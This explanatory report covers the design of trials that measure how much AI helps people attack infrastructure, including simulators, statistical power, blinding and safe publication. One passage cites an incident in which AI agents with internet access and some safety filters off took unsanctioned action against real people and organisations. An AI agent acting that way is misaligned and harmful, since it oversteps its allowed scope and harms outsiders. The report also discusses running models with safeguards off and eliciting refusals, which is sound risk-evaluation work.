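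In the rerun, one model used progress that another model had made on the same target. Researchers have to reset a simulated system after every attempt, or later participants may get credit for earlier ones' work.

Hacking contests offer larger samples but weaker comparisons. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that about 73% of 120 AI-assisted teams in one contest finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Because teams chose whether to use AI instead of being randomly assigned, the difference of 27 percentage points can't be taken as the absolute uplift from AI. The teams that entered with AI agents may have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

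Another contest study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), gave all 41 participants an AI assistant and compared them with AI agents working alone. This comparison can show whether adding a person improves on AI alone, but it can't show whether the assistant helped the participants, because none of them competed without it.

A search of research preprints found no comparable trial on infrastructure, only simulated control systems, software tools and tests of AI agents. Governments may have run trials in secret.

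### A safe trial for infrastructure

Participants could work on an invented town with a simulated water company, power grid and railway. Suitable software exists, such as *ICS-SimLab* (2025), which simulates industrial control systems for research. The tasks should resemble a maintenance engineer's job: explaining how an unfamiliar pumping station works, finding and fixing a simulated fault, or predicting which of several breakdowns would delay the most trains. To test practical skill, participants could assemble a harmless mechanism from incomplete instructions.

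Inventing the equipment keeps participants from learning anything they could use against a real site. But it also removes an advantage that AI would have in reality, since a model may have been trained on the manuals for real equipment. A reasonable compromise is to keep the general engineering realistic, invent the local details, and give all participants the same documents.

Researchers would recruit novices and engineers and, within each group, randomly assign participants to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI. Evidence conflicts on which group would benefit more. RAND's trial hints that novices would, while *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training may benefit more because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Averaging the two groups could hide a large effect in one of them.

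Vaccaro and colleagues would add a condition in which AI does the tasks alone. This matters because people using a model sometimes do worse than the model does by itself. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices probably had older models, which would explain some of the gap. But when a model alone outperforms a person using it, a trial may underestimate what that person could do after more practice.

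Keeping AI away from the internet-only group takes effort now that search engines show AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, yet four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional use. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 15%, and a fifth of the internet-only group secretly use it and benefit just as much. That group's success rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%, and the measured uplift falls from 10 percentage points to 8. Bonuses for success make participants try as hard as an attacker might, but they also give the internet-only group a reason to cheat. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest letting participants admit at the end that they broke the rules, without losing their pay.

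The model should stay the same throughout the trial. One interviewee noticed that a model began refusing more requests after an update, and the team no longer had access to the earlier version. Companies could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version until the trial ends.

Researchers also have to isolate any AI agent from the outside world. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters turned off took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An agent in an infrastructure trial should be able to reach only the simulator, and participants should browse the web on a separate computer.

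Specialists should grade the results without knowing who had AI. In the biology trial, couriers mixed samples from both groups before handing them over. Written plans are harder to disguise because a grader may recognise a chatbot's style. Participants should therefore give short answers on a fixed form, and the simulator should score whatever it can. The participants themselves will still know whether they have AI, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

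### Safeguards on or off

A trial that leaves safeguards on tests the product as sold, including its refusals. In RAND's cyber trial, half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. Refusals therefore slowed some people down, though the trial could not show how much better they would have done without refusals.

The first trial should be run with safeguards off, so that it tests the underlying model. If people gain nothing even then, safeguards have little to prevent. If they gain a lot, a second AI group with safeguards on would show how much of the gain the safeguards remove.

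Harmless tasks make that second comparison difficult. A chatbot would not normally refuse to help repair an imaginary pump, so safeguards could look useless in the trial and still stop a real attacker. Researchers could ask some participants to disrupt the invented system instead, which should trigger refusals more realistically. They would have to keep those conversations confidential, because a record of which requests worked would help attackers.

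### How many people it takes

Suppose that 5% of people succeed at baseline and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 15%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if AI makes no difference, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

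where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. With these success rates,

n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 138.

With 138 people per group, two groups of novices and two of engineers would require 552 people. Adding one group of novices and one of engineers who use the AI with its safeguards on would bring the total to 828. A more conservative statistical test, which is safer when successes are rare, would need about 160 people per group.

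| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 715 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 | 228 |
| 5% | 25% | 47 | 77 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 | 130 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% statistical power because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They suggest designing studies to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. That threshold is too high for infrastructure, since a doubling could matter a great deal if many people attempt attacks.

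Most existing trials are smaller than this. The studies Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial had eight. With eight people split equally between two groups, the difference would be statistically significant only if all four people in one group succeeded and all four in the other failed.

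The table also shows that a doubling from 20% to 40% takes far fewer people to detect than a doubling from 5% to 10%. Researchers should therefore choose tasks that a fair number of people, but not nearly everyone, can do unaided. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly managed the task, so AI had little room to improve on their results. A pilot with 30 or 40 people would show whether a task was roughly the right difficulty.

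Making a trial more realistic tends to limit how many people can take part. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), which was not about AI, had skilled participants spend two days breaking into a simulated business network, with 19 to 22 people in each of three rounds. Combining a large trial of short tasks with a small one like this would probably be more informative than running either alone.

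A trial needs even more people to show that AI does not help. A finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small, so researchers should decide in advance what increase would worry them and test whether they can rule it out. If the baseline success rate is 5% and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points.

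### What harmless tasks miss

Even a large trial would measure only part of the risk. Participants don't have to obtain materials, get past a guard or risk prison, and they take part because they are paid. The trial can estimate how AI changes the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not how many more people would attempt an attack.

Each trial also covers only a few ways of doing harm. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that a lack of uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. Small gains at several steps of an attack can also multiply, even though a trial of any one step might find no significant gain.

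Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether scores on a harmless task predict scores on similar tasks that the researchers did not use to choose it. For example, they suggest that scores on the harmless task should explain at least a quarter of the variation in the other scores. This is a useful minimum, but it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and nobody can check whether the scores predict success in a real attack.

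Volunteers also differ from the attackers they represent. Students may have more schooling and less determination than a saboteur. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many of the people a trial is supposed to represent. Volunteers may get less practice with AI than an attacker who has months to prepare. The biology trial gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for it to analyse.

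### How fast results age

A trial that finds little uplift can be wrong about current models by the time it is published. RAND's trial took about eight months from its first sessions to publication. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, the length would more than triple in eight months (2^(8 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 3.3). Uplift would not necessarily triple too, and AISI calls such measures inexact predictors of performance.

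To keep up with new models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using a formula to predict a model's uplift from its scores on standard tests, and reserving human trials for spot checks. Standard tests are cheap, but there have been too few trials so far to fit such a formula well. It would probably also have failed in spring 2026, when the important change was the shift from chatbots that gave advice to agents that did the work.

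A simpler method is to keep the simulator and tasks secret and test every major new model on them without a human user. If a model alone does better than the people with AI did in the last trial, that trial is out of date. This would cost little, judging by the $20 RAND spent on its rerun. A low score would be less informative, because a person and a model together may succeed where the model alone fails.

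### Publishing without helping attackers

Other researchers need to know a study's design, the number of participants, the time allowed, the exact models, whether safeguards were on, and the results with their margins of error. None of this helps an attacker much. The tasks, conversations and prompts could help an attacker, as could a detailed account of where AI was most useful. RAND's statement that novices gained most at the beginning is about the right level of detail for the public.

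Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues propose letting companies and government testers see more under controlled access. The biology trial had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts who weighed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders had a seat on the board. A future trial should keep funders off its board because a funder may prefer one result to another.

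Secrecy can also distort the evidence. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were never likely to be published, for security or commercial reasons. If companies publish reassuring trials and withhold alarming ones, or the reverse, the public record will be misleading even if every published trial is sound. Researchers can guard against this by registering the design with a government institute before they start and committing to publish at least the main result.

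### What investigators should record after an incident

Trials test volunteers, so investigators still have to find out how much AI has helped actual attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. Such a database should also cover physical sabotage and include cases in which investigators looked for AI use and found none.

| What to record | What it would show |
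|---|---|
| Whether anyone checked for AI use, and on which devices or accounts | The difference between "none found" and "nobody looked" |
| The model, its version, the dates and whether safeguards were on | Which system testers should examine |
| The attacker's training, earlier attempts and other sources of help | What he could probably have done without AI |
| What had stopped him before he asked, and what happened afterwards | Whether AI removed a bottleneck |
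| Which advice he followed, and whether it was right | Help received and errors introduced |
| Time spent on each stage | Possible time saved |
| Failed and abandoned attempts as well as successes | Whether AI users succeed more often |

The first row matters because it can change the reported rate of AI use. Suppose a country records 200 incidents, and investigators check 40 of them for AI use and find it in 10. A newspaper could report that AI played a part in 5% of incidents, but the rate among the incidents checked was 25%. The true rate across all 200 could be lower than 25% if investigators mainly checked cases that looked suspicious.

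Comparing the success rates of attackers with and without AI would still not prove that AI made the difference, because the two groups may differ in skill. Investigators could also run a small experiment, recreating an obstacle that an attacker overcame with AI in a harmless simulation and giving it to 20 people with backgrounds similar to his, who have internet access but no AI. If 18 of them solved it in the time the attacker took, he probably did not need AI for that step. If only one did, that would be much stronger evidence than any chat log that AI made the difference.
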